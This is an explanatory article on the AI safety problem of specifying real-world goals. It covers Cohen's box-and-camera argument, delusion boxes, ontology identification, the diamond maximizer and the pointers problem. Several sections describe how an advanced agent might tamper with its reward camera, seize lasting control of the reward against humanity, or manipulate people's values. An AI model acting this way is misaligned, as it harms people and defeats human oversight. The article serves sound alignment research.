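# The inability to specify any real-world goal for an artificial agent

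## What the problem is, and Michael Cohen's box that displays how good the world is

The inability to specify any real-world goal for an artificial agent is a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. People who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, such as the state of a house or the health of a patient. But the agent receives only data, and it chooses its actions by a rule that refers to those data. Engineers know how to make an agent pursue a certain kind of data, such as a high score, but no one has shown how to make a highly capable agent that reliably pursues what the data are meant to measure.

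A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the basic terms. Its control program is an agent: it takes in information and chooses actions. Its observations are the data from its sensors, a camera and a dust sensor. While the robot learns, its makers may also give it a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing, which they might compute from the dust sensor's readings. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible state or history, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. The owner's utility function ranks a clean living room above a dirty one, whatever the sensor registers. To plan a route, the program needs a world model, an internal account of how the world works that it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The kinds of things and states in the model (walls, furniture, squares of floor) are its ontology. The dust under the sofa, which the program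 infers but never observes, is a latent variable.

A real-world goal is met or not depending on the state of the world, regardless of what the agent observes or receives as reward. For example, "the floor is free of dust" is a real-world goal, but "the dust sensor reads zero" is not, because tape over the sensor would satisfy it even if the floor were dusty.

Choosing the wrong goal is a different failure. If the owner asks for bare floors and the robot throws out a child's half-built model railway, the robot has a goal about the world, but the owner chose it badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study an error of this kind in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions, the rules that compute reward, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Choosing a better goal would fix that, but it wouldn't help the owner of the robot with tape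 on its sensor, as long as the robot can only be given goals through the sensor.

The problem got its name in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In 2019 Wei Dai posted a list there titled *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, which already included misspecified or incorrectly learned goals. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen replied that this wording misplaced the likely failure, because it brings to mind designers who mean to maximize conscious flourishing and accidentally maximize dopamine in large brains. Cohen wrote that the largest technical problem was that "we don't know how to align an agent with any goal." Wei Dai asked what to call this problem and suggested "wireheading," an older word for an agent's tampering with its own reward. Cohen proposed the phrase about "any 'real-world' goal," which was added to the list on June 13, 2019.

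### A perfect measure, seen through a camera

Cohen's comment also contained a thought experiment, which *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) developed into a formal argument. The thought experiment sets aside the questions of what is good and how to measure it by supposing that we have a box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be.

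In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen described the natural way to use the box. A program sees the number on the display, learns how its actions change that number, and chooses the actions that raise it. This is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial to collect as much reward as it can. Much of the field takes for granted the "reward hypothesis," that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis as one of the three dogmas.

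The computer still has to receive the number shown on the box. In Cohen's setup, a camera points at the display, character-recognition software reads the image, and the result becomes the agent's reward. Someone could type in "make the world better" instead, but Cohen says there is no clear way for a program that selects actions to use that text, along with its observations and possible actions, to produce behavior that does what the text means. He has seen no convincing proposal for doing this, though he does not call it impossible.

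Nor can the designers hand the agent a finished account of how the world works. For chess they can supply code that gives the effect of every move. Nobody has such code for the Earth, so the agent must learn what its actions do, and that includes learning where its reward comes from. At least two hypotheses fit its experience. On the box hypothesis, reward equals the number that the box displays. On the camera hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees. (Cohen's terms are "distal" and "proximal," for far from the agent's computation and near to it. Further hypotheses lie along the same chain, such as one about the signal in the wire behind the camera.)

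Bayes' rule shows how evidence bears on the pair. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to that observation. Let the agent start out thinking the box hypothesis four times as likely as its rival. On an ordinary day the box displays 0.6, the camera sees 0.6, and the reward is 0.6. If there is one chance in a thousand of a glitch, both hypotheses gave that reward a probability of 0.999:

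odds after one ordinary day = 4 × (0.999 / 0.999) = 4

odds after a thousand ordinary days = 4 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 4

Any amount of normal experience leaves the agent where it began. Now a sheet of paper marked 1 goes up in front of the camera while the box still displays 0.6, and a reward of 1 arrives. On the box hypothesis only a glitch could have produced it, and we can allow that the full one chance in a thousand. On the camera hypothesis it was what should happen:

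odds after the paper = 4 × (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.004

That is about 250 to 1 in favor of the camera hypothesis. Without glitches, the probability of the box hypothesis would drop to zero at once. No experiment can favor the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis, because whenever the display and the camera's view disagree, the machinery passes on the camera's view. An agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased its designers, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that." The agent has made no mistake, because its reward does come from the camera, and the hypothesis its designers hoped it would adopt is a false description of the apparatus they built.

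One of the interviewers proposed, as a fix, holding up papers during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this also requires a signal, such as a button that the designers press. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button," which fits all the data as well as before. But the new hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough changes like this could make it too complicated for an agent ever to consider.

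### Six assumptions, and ways to break them

So far this shows only what the agent would learn if the paper went up. To argue that a very advanced agent would put it there, and that the result would be catastrophic, the 2022 paper relies on six assumptions. Cohen repeats them in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unfamiliar surroundings, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
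2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what new knowledge costs against what it is worth.
3. It has no large built-in bias that makes it dismiss the camera hypothesis in advance.
4. A test between the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about. The achievement in question is lasting control over the reward.
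6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one, such as humanity, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions support the claim about goals. The last two imply that a wrong goal leads to disaster, because an agent that has settled on the camera hypothesis can always make the camera's view a little more secure against comets or people, and every such measure uses energy that people need for something else.

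The third assumption fails in small worlds. For a program that has only encountered chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "there is a planet with a computer on it, and reward comes when that computer records a win." Such a program would never test the second idea. But a robot that must understand cameras and computers to do its job already has the concepts that make up the camera hypothesis, and can easily combine them.

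A rough calculation shows how the second and fourth work together. Suppose the odds are four to one against the camera hypothesis, giving it a probability of 0.2, and that honest work earns 0.6 per step while control of the camera would earn 1. If the camera hypothesis is true, finding out gains the agent 0.4 on each remaining step, so the expected gain from the test is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per step. If the agent gives up one step of honest work to run the test, it loses 0.6. The expected gain exceeds this loss once eight or more steps remain (0.6 / 0.08 = 7.5), and an agent planning over years has millions of steps left.

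One remedy is to make the agent myopic, so that the fourth assumption no longer holds. An agent that counts only its next five rewards should leave the paper alone. Myopia has to be designed carefully, because an agent that counts only the coming hour's rewards might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour. Cohen has also proposed sealing a myopic agent in a room with its human operator until the episode ends. This targets the fifth assumption by leaving the agent no route to the outside world.

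The second assumption does not hold for a risk-averse agent. Cohen designed a theoretical agent that keeps many models of the world, judges each plan by the worst of the plausible ones, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. Some model will always predict a bad outcome for a radically new plan, so the agent does not try risky experiments. The assumption also fails for a quantilizer, which imitates only a person's better performances, for example the top tenth by reward, and so does nothing a person would never do. This safeguard can fail if the model of the person is uncertain. If the model gives strange actions a one-in-a-million chance merely because it cannot rule them out, a quantilizer that picks from the top trillionth can choose them, and it becomes an ordinary maximizer again.

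The argument does not apply to pure imitation, because a program that predicts what a person would do next is not planning toward a goal. Cohen would prefer that developers go no further than imitation, but many will want more than a copy of human performance.

Changing the kind of evidence does not help much. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward and instead infers the purpose behind human actions by watching them. But those actions reach it as recordings, and everything it has watched reliably resulted in human-like actions being recorded. The agent could therefore hypothesize that this result was the purpose.

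The essay also acknowledges a gap in the paper's argument, which requires that the agent be able to test which number determines its reward. An agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards can't run such a test, so it stays uncertain permanently and maximizes a weighted average of the two numbers. With the odds used above, the weights would be 0.8 for the number on the box and 0.2 for the number in front of the camera. A capable enough agent would do nearly everything possible to raise both, by fixing a 1 in front of the lens and improving the world. This comes closer to a real-world goal than any of the other escapes, but it works only because the designers gave up correcting the agent.

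Cohen accepts that the assumptions could be false. On deliberately optimistic terms, he estimates a 40 percent chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40 percent of the very advanced agents whose makers don't try to avoid the argument.

The idea has a forerunner. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), offered four idealized agents a "delusion box," a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. The agents were variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of a reward maximizer with no limit on its computing power. The reward seeker sets its reward to 1 forever. It does so at the latest when its probability that the device exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the device; if r is 0.5, that is two chances in three. The prediction seeker feeds itself a predictable sequence. The knowledge seeker mostly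 leaves the device alone, since it learns nothing from data it wrote. The goal seeker is the telling case. It receives no reward, only a utility function that marks its goal as achieved or not, and it uses the device anyway, because that function takes the agent's observations as its input. (A utility function that refers to the agent's world model instead is the obvious thing to try next.)

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

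All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes that for trained systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner pictures a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Every press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as those for recognizing trash, gripping it, and dropping it in. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner argues that it still has no reason to press the button, because no earlier press strengthened a computation aimed at doing so. It even has a reason to stay away, because if it cares about trash, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about something else.

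Turner grants that training selects the agents that collect the most reward, but answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object around, training favors seeking red things exactly as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly want other things. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but considers this irrelevant to trained systems. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a program's behavior directly from reward and give it no separate model of its surroundings to plan with.

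Cohen replies with the case of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. On its first attempts it cannot know what the game rewards, so to do well it must guess where reward comes from, test the guess and exploit the answer. Cohen counts this as deliberately optimizing reward, and an agent that has found the method useful in games has reason to try it elsewhere. He grants that a chess program doesn't need this method. He told Hear This Idea that saying the program "just wants to win at chess" is another way of saying that it has an enormous bias toward one hypothesis about its reward. As for evolution, it is slow and selects only on lives that people actually lead, so it has not had time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world model, by contrast, can train an agent on situations that have never occurred.

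Some of the comments under Turner's essay support the same conclusion. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will drift toward reward-seeking. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is most likely where reward always departs slightly from what the trainers want. For example, an agent that learns from human ratings can nearly always score a bit higher by working out what will earn the highest rating. Steve Byrnes, who has written about reward and the brain, is less sure. He thinks early training might leave an agent wanting to complete the task, to get the reward, or both, and finds it hard to predict which.

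An answer posted under *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example from Turner's own model-free setting. A network chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to choose left and keeps doing so after the levers swap. A second network has memory and receives a record of its past rewards. It is trained by the same method while the levers keep swapping, and its connections are then frozen. After another swap, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches. So a training method that does not build in reward-seeking can still produce a network that tracks reward. This supports Cohen's first assumption but does not address the disputed case, because with two levers, getting the reward and doing the task are the same thing.

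The later exchange was about that difference. One critic of Cohen's essay described a monk who predicts that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines it because he knows it would change what he seeks. The monk's example was meant to show that knowing where reward comes from need not make it one's aim. Cohen answered that the deeper motive doesn't matter if the agent pursues whatever its rewards mark as success. Another reader replied that a player who wants a high score may not want to get it by cheating, and that such a player does not behave like a reward maximizer once cheating is possible.

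This last reply identifies the step that Cohen's argument leaves unproved. Mastering new games shows that an agent treats reward as evidence about what to do. The camera hypothesis also requires the agent to value a reward it has forged, which does not follow. Engineering details could determine whether it does. *Reward Function Design* explains that many systems evaluate their plans with a learned estimate of reward and use the true reward only after they have acted. Covering the camera is unlike any plan in training, so it is unclear how highly the estimate would rate it.

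Turner's argument also has a gap. The trash robot shows how an agent could come to care about trash, but the example does not guarantee that the agent would keep caring about it through long training in which attending to the reward always earns slightly more reward. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins and training can strengthen it. Turner still expects that such training alone will not produce an agent that primarily seeks reward. Even if Turner is right and the trained agent has a goal about the world, the designers did not specify that goal. The agent may care about trash or about red things, and both goals produce the same behavior during training.

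## Writing the goal into the agent's own model: the corridor and the diamond maximizer

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents chose the delusion box, and the goals of all three depended on the data they received. The natural remedy is to compute utility from something other than that data. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent first learn a world model from its observations and actions, and then compute utility from that model. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but based on his model of the house, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Because he wants the dogs to be well, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would leave him wrong about them.

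Hibbard worked the idea out for a world of three bits. They run through a fixed cycle, except that one of them comes out wrong about once in a hundred steps. The agent sees two of the bits and can overwrite what it sees, which serves as its delusion box. At each step it gets a utility of 1 if it correctly guesses the third bit, which it never sees. The third bit always copies the value that one of the visible bits had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can be right every time. If it overwrites its view, it misses the random errors, and after a hundred steps it would be right only about two times in three, so it leaves its observations alone. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general version, in which an agent gains nothing by deluding itself if its utility depends only on the state behind the delusion.

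*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) adapts the remedy to agents that maximize reward. In its example, an agent moves around a small grid and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can also collect fake diamonds, which work like pictures taped to its camera lens. An ordinary reward maximizer fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The fake diamonds then earn no reward, provided that the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

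That condition is hard to meet because two models can encode the same belief differently. One model might record 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would encourage the opposite behavior if the agent switched to the second. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent improvements to its own model. Everitt and colleagues can remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if it will keep its current model, but someone still has to write a reward function that reads the model correctly.

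Cohen objects, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, that the remedy works only in a known environment, because the designers would have to write a perfect world model by hand. But Hibbard's agent learns its model, and its designers supply only a specification for it to match against what it has learned. In the three-bit world, the specification is "the variable that I don't observe." For an agent in the real world, Hibbard suggests something like "John Smith is healthy," with photographs and other details to help the agent identify John Smith.

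But a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once, and Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm without providing one. So a weaker form of Cohen's objection still applies. The designers can let the agent learn its own model, but they then need a way to find what the goal refers to in a model whose form they didn't know in advance. This problem is called ontology identification.

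### A corridor with one cell too many

Even if designers understand an agent's first model, the agent may later replace it. Peter de Blanc studied a very simple case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. Its utility function assigns 1 to standing in the fourth cell, at the right end, and 0 to standing elsewhere. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. Its utility function assigns no value to a fifth cell, so it needs a new utility function.

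De Blanc builds it from a map, φ, which takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility, written U∘φ, is the old utility averaged over that distribution:

utility of a new cell = sum over old cells of (probability that φ gives the old cell) × (utility of the old cell)

De Blanc looks for a φ that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. The map φ translates a cell in the new corridor into the old model, the old model predicts the result of a step, and a second map translates that prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree about what the agent will see. A program starts from random maps and adjusts them little by little to reduce the total mismatch. It uses only how the cells connect and how they look, not their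 names.

The program got stuck in several different places, and this is the best map it found in ten runs:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal has utilities (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new utilities are the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

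De Blanc worked out only that goal, but the same matrix can translate others. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0), the matrix's second row would give new utilities of about (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The new middle cell is then worth about half as much as the second cell. The agent will still head for the second cell if nothing prevents it, but it would prefer the middle cell for certain to a 40 percent chance of the second. Whether that preference is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell. For example, if it was sent there to use a charging socket, the middle cell should be worth nothing.

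The goal that survived intact was also the easiest one in the corridor. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so requiring both models to predict the same observations is enough to identify that cell. The inner cells all look alike, so the requirement is much less useful for telling them apart. By de Blanc's figures, translating the middle cell from the new model to the old and back has only a 28 percent chance of returning the same cell, although he remarks that the round trip nearly recovers the starting point. The remedy was needed for goals like these, which concern things the agent can't directly see.

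De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it becomes too slow to compute when there are many. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and it leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The two corridors differ by only one cell. De Blanc also gives a harder example, in which an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model that may contain no reference to atoms.

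### Why unlimited computing power does not find the diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up this kind of case in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The article asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise, since anyone can measure it by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. Yudkowsky also gives the program unlimited computing power, a processor that nothing in the world can interfere with, and no rivals of its own kind. A real agent has none of these advantages. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses, it is a physical part of the world it has to model.

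AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer that Ring and Orseau also studied, uses computer programs as its hypotheses. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that should follow. Before any evidence, a program of n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. As AIXI gains experience, it eliminates programs that predict wrongly. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain.

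To make AIXI maximize diamonds, the designers would have to replace "reward" in that last step with "number of diamonds." But they know the meaning of only each program's output, which stands for the bits coming from a webcam. The rest of the program can be anything that predicts those bits well. One program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world in an unknown format. Another might simulate a whole universe in which an intelligent civilization evolves, and get its predictions by inducing that civilization to guess the next bit. To count diamonds there, a utility function would have to find the civilization and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilization had kept track of the diamonds outside. The designers could make pictures of diamonds the goal instead, since pictures are observations, but then AIXI would arrange for its webcam to receive pictures.

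Yudkowsky's next agent, AIXI-atomic, avoids this problem by considering only hypotheses that its designers can read. The designers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms in a fixed format, where the number 6 marks a carbon atom and a list after it names the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Yudkowsky also grants that the simulated physics fits everything the designers have observed, and that the agent can work out its own webcam feed from each simulated universe.

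Then the agent does experiments in our universe, which is quantum-mechanical. No classical universe has matching laws, but one can still produce matching data if it contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. That is the simplest hypothesis AIXI-atomic can form that fits its data, so it tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the imaginary computer. It gives no value to the diamonds in our universe, which on this hypothesis are only patterns in a simulation. Yudkowsky leaves open what the agent would do next.

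A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, which means restating a utility function in a new ontology so that it still concerns the same things in the world. He writes that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is a candidate for very small worlds, but it works only for an agent that adopts a second model. AIXI-atomic never adopts one, because it can make its first model fit any evidence.

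The two agents fail for different reasons. AIXI-atomic fails because of an unknown substrate, meaning that its designers were wrong about what diamonds are ultimately made of. The problem with AIXI is an unknown representation. Its designers could know all of physics and still be unable to find the diamonds in a program that predicts well. Writing the utility function in terms of quantum fields would fix AIXI-atomic for now, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

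For any agent people could build, the representation is the more urgent problem. Such an agent can't model the world atom by atom. It might model wings when designing an airplane, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when designing a reactor. It is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, and each such change could break a utility function tied to the old format.

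One possible approach is to make the hypotheses readable without restricting them to one theory of physics. Yudkowsky imagines a rich language of causes and categories in which the best explanation of the data would already contain a category for diamond. A program could then search for that category by description, as things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Hibbard's three-bit agent does something similar on a tiny scale, using networks of cause and effect, which Yudkowsky also mentions as a starting point. But a complicated world may have no natural description in the chosen language. The best hypothesis might then be a network that simulates some other program, and the search would again be unable to find the diamonds.

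### Whether carbon-14 counts

Suppose the search succeeds and the agent learns about neutrons, including that some carbon atoms have two more than usual. These carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but they are heavier and slowly decay into nitrogen. The old utility function counted "carbon atoms" without distinguishing between the two kinds. A jeweler might not care about the difference, but someone who wanted diamonds to last a million years would. No fact about physics settles whether the original goal included carbon-14.

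Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Everyone could agree on a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters, because people formed the category "person" around clear cases. Redefining the category in terms of brain regions and mental abilities decides the question, even if the person redefining it only meant to update the biology. So utility rebinding can involve a value judgment as well as a translation.

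He suggests handling the parts separately. A formula might at least rebind the goal to ordinary carbon, and the agent could recognize doubtful cases and ask its programmers about them. But the agent also has to find the programmers in its new model. If its goal system described them as made of fundamental carbon atoms, it may conclude that they don't exist.

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an agent extend its goal to new cases the way people extend their values, using preferences about values, such as a liking for simplicity, consistency and caution. Where these preferences leave several answers open, the agent would act on a conservative mixture of those answers. The diamond maximizer, for example, could give carbon-14 only partial value. The mixture would avoid the worst mistakes, but someone must still decide which preferences about values the agent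 should have.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano thinks the diamond example misplaces the problem. In comments under the Arbital article, he argued that any serious method would have the agent learn from what it perceives what a word such as "programmer" refers to. If the agent adopted a new theory of physics, the same process could teach it the meaning again. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. In his view, AIXI-atomic's problem arises only for designers who write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, an approach he says everyone already regards as a dead end.

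Six months later he still considered the objection serious, and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. Christiano called the difficulty an artifact of the toy example, because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to define them by hand. When he pressed people at MIRI, they fell back on a subtler justification that he had not seen anyone write up. But he conceded that there seemed to be a real problem about "getting agents to actually care about stuff in the real world."

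The way people handle new physics supports him, since jewelers did not lose interest in diamonds when physicists discovered quarks. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that people don't always adapt so well. Some feel that if reality is only atoms, it has no room for love or persons, and he sees this as a failure to find what they value in a new model.

The objection rules out AIXI-atomic as a model of how a competent team would fail, but it does not show that learning would do better, because a meaning learned from perceptions is subject to the ambiguity that Cohen found in reward. An agent that learns "diamond" from labeled pictures has as much evidence for "whatever leads people to attach this label" as for "whatever is made of carbon in this arrangement." Christiano argues that one learning process can preserve a concept when the agent's model of physics changes, but that helps only if the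 process learned the right concept to begin with.

### Goals that need no translation

Some later work studies when a goal can safely pass from one model to another. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes models by numerical features and defines a "linear ontology translation," which recovers each feature of one model as a weighted sum of the other's features. Where such a translation exists, a utility function that is a weighted sum of the old features carries over exactly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but lead to much the same behavior, and a simplified world model can likewise leave the best plan unchanged. Checking whether the best plan stays the same is a useful test for a change of representation, but it can't decide between the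 two readings in the carbon-14 case, which call for different actions.

Another approach is to choose goals that every ontology already contains. Vanessa Kosoy begins *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* by showing that a reward attached to hidden states can be impossible to learn. If two states have different rewards but produce the same observations whatever the agent does, the agent can never learn which one it is in. So Kosoy attaches the reward to what would happen under every possible course of action. Two models that make all the same predictions about this then give the same reward, whatever objects they contain.

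This still allows goals about things the agent rarely sees. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. The agent can open a shutter and look, but opening it sets the machinery moving wildly and ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and work for paperclips it can't see. Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind there is some experiment whose result, on average, gives the correct value.

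The designers still have to choose that reward, and if a picture behind the window could pass the experiment, the delusion box problem would return. Kosoy leaves open how to get a suitable reward from a goal written in a particular ontology, and sees no reason to expect that de Blanc's map would produce one. The approach also has trouble with a robot bodyguard that should sacrifice itself to save someone, because once the robot is gone, it can't run an experiment to check whether the person lived.

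In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel take the idea further by defining the agent's preferences over which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. A computation is the same whether atoms, quantum fields or something still undiscovered carries it out, so the preferences still apply when the agent adopts a new theory of physics. A goal about people could survive such a change if what matters about a person is a computation, but it is less clear which computation a diamond would be.

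The theory also restricts what the agent can want. Under its "monotonicity principle," running more computations can never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe is the worst outcome. But most people can imagine a life worse than not existing. Kosoy regards this conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, and says every solution found so far requires accepting something philosophically strange.

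## Goals that depend on human concepts: the pointers problem

A chemist can define diamond without mentioning what anyone thinks about it, but most things people want depend on concepts in human minds. For example, they want their friends to be happy and their streets to be safe, and no physics textbook defines "happy" or "safe". An agent that serves such wishes has to start from somebody else's world model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explained why this is hard.

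Wentworth begins with an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Few of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a similar world without the genocide. Any mass graves that do appear will probably be in pictures of news broadcasts, and the AI may learn only that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news.

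To see how this goes wrong, suppose the AI has two plans and the person wants as few people harmed as possible. The utility of a plan is then minus the number of people it harms.

| | People harmed | Harms reported | True utility | Estimate if the person trusts the reports | Estimate if the person assumes half of harms go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
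| Plan B | 40 | 5 | −40 | −5 | −10 |

A person who trusts the reports picks plan B, which harms four times as many people. Adjusting for missing reports doesn't help if the person makes the same adjustment for both plans. To choose correctly, the person would have to know that reporters find every harm under plan A and only one in eight under plan B. An AI that searches through thousands of plans makes the error worse, because the plan with the best estimated outcome is likely to be one whose harms go unreported unusually often.

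The AI should therefore pursue the person's actual utility instead of their estimate of it. Wentworth argues that nobody knows how to say what the actual utility is outside the person's own world model.

### Strangers and ghosts

Wentworth represents the person as a textbook decision maker. The person's world model is a causal network, a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. The person takes the action with the highest expected utility:

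expected utility of an action = sum over possible worlds of (probability of that world if the person takes the action, according to the person's model) × (utility of that world)

The person observes only a few of the variables, such as the light reaching their eyes. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent variables, and utility depends mostly on these. So the person may never learn how much utility an action produced. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, you don't get what you wanted, even though you may never find out.

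People also care about strangers they will never meet or even think about. Suppose utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on. If a decision affects only the third person, the decision maker can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms, which don't change. An observer therefore learns nothing about the other terms from the decision. Someone who cares about distant strangers and someone who doesn't will make the same choices as long as none of them affects a stranger. An AI that learns values by watching choices can't tell these two people apart, although its own actions might affect the strangers a great deal.

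Finally, some people value the happiness of ghosts, and they want the ghosts to actually be happy. If ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what the AI should do. Wentworth calls talk of satisfying such values in the real world "a type error," a programmer's term for giving a function a kind of input it can't accept.

The AI could try to avoid the difficulty by using the person's own world model, for example by describing its possible actions and asking the person to rank them. The results would then be only as good as the person's predictions, and a premodern thinker would have had no idea what genetic engineering would do. Or the AI could use its own, better model, but that model might not contain the variables that the person's utility depends on. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and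 what "correspond" means. Wentworth chose the name because these variables feel to the person like pointers to real things, and he thinks some of them are. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees form a pattern, since you can learn something about one tree by examining another.

### Demski's bridges and variants

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and had used the word since 2017. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski considered a system that, like Hibbard's agent, computes utility from a learned world model. But this system learns from labeled examples which states of the model count as building a bridge. A video of bridge-building played in front of its camera shouldn't fool it, and when its model changes, it can relearn the category from the old examples, much as Christiano suggested for diamonds.

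But people supplied the labels, which creates the same ambiguity as in Cohen's box. The category "situations that people labeled as bridge-building for this system" fits the examples at least as well as the intended category. More examples can't rule it out, because that would take an example that people labeled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Demski suggested asking people about imaginary worlds that contain bridges but no one to label them, but the AI would then have to explain states of its own model in terms people understand.

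In January 2021 Demski published a follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, to separate several difficulties that readers were treating as one. People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI to just maximize their evaluations, so someone has to define what a better evaluation would be. Designers can't write out human values in full, so they need a short instruction that leads the AI to learn them. People's behavior doesn't determine what they value, and Stuart Armstrong has shown that a learner that prefers simple explanations can still end up with exactly the opposite values. Even an AI that extracted someone's values correctly might not share the ontology they are expressed in. An AI that was unsure about people's values would also have a reason to manipulate people into having values that are easier to satisfy. Demski took Wentworth's essay to be mainly about the mismatch between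 ontologies.

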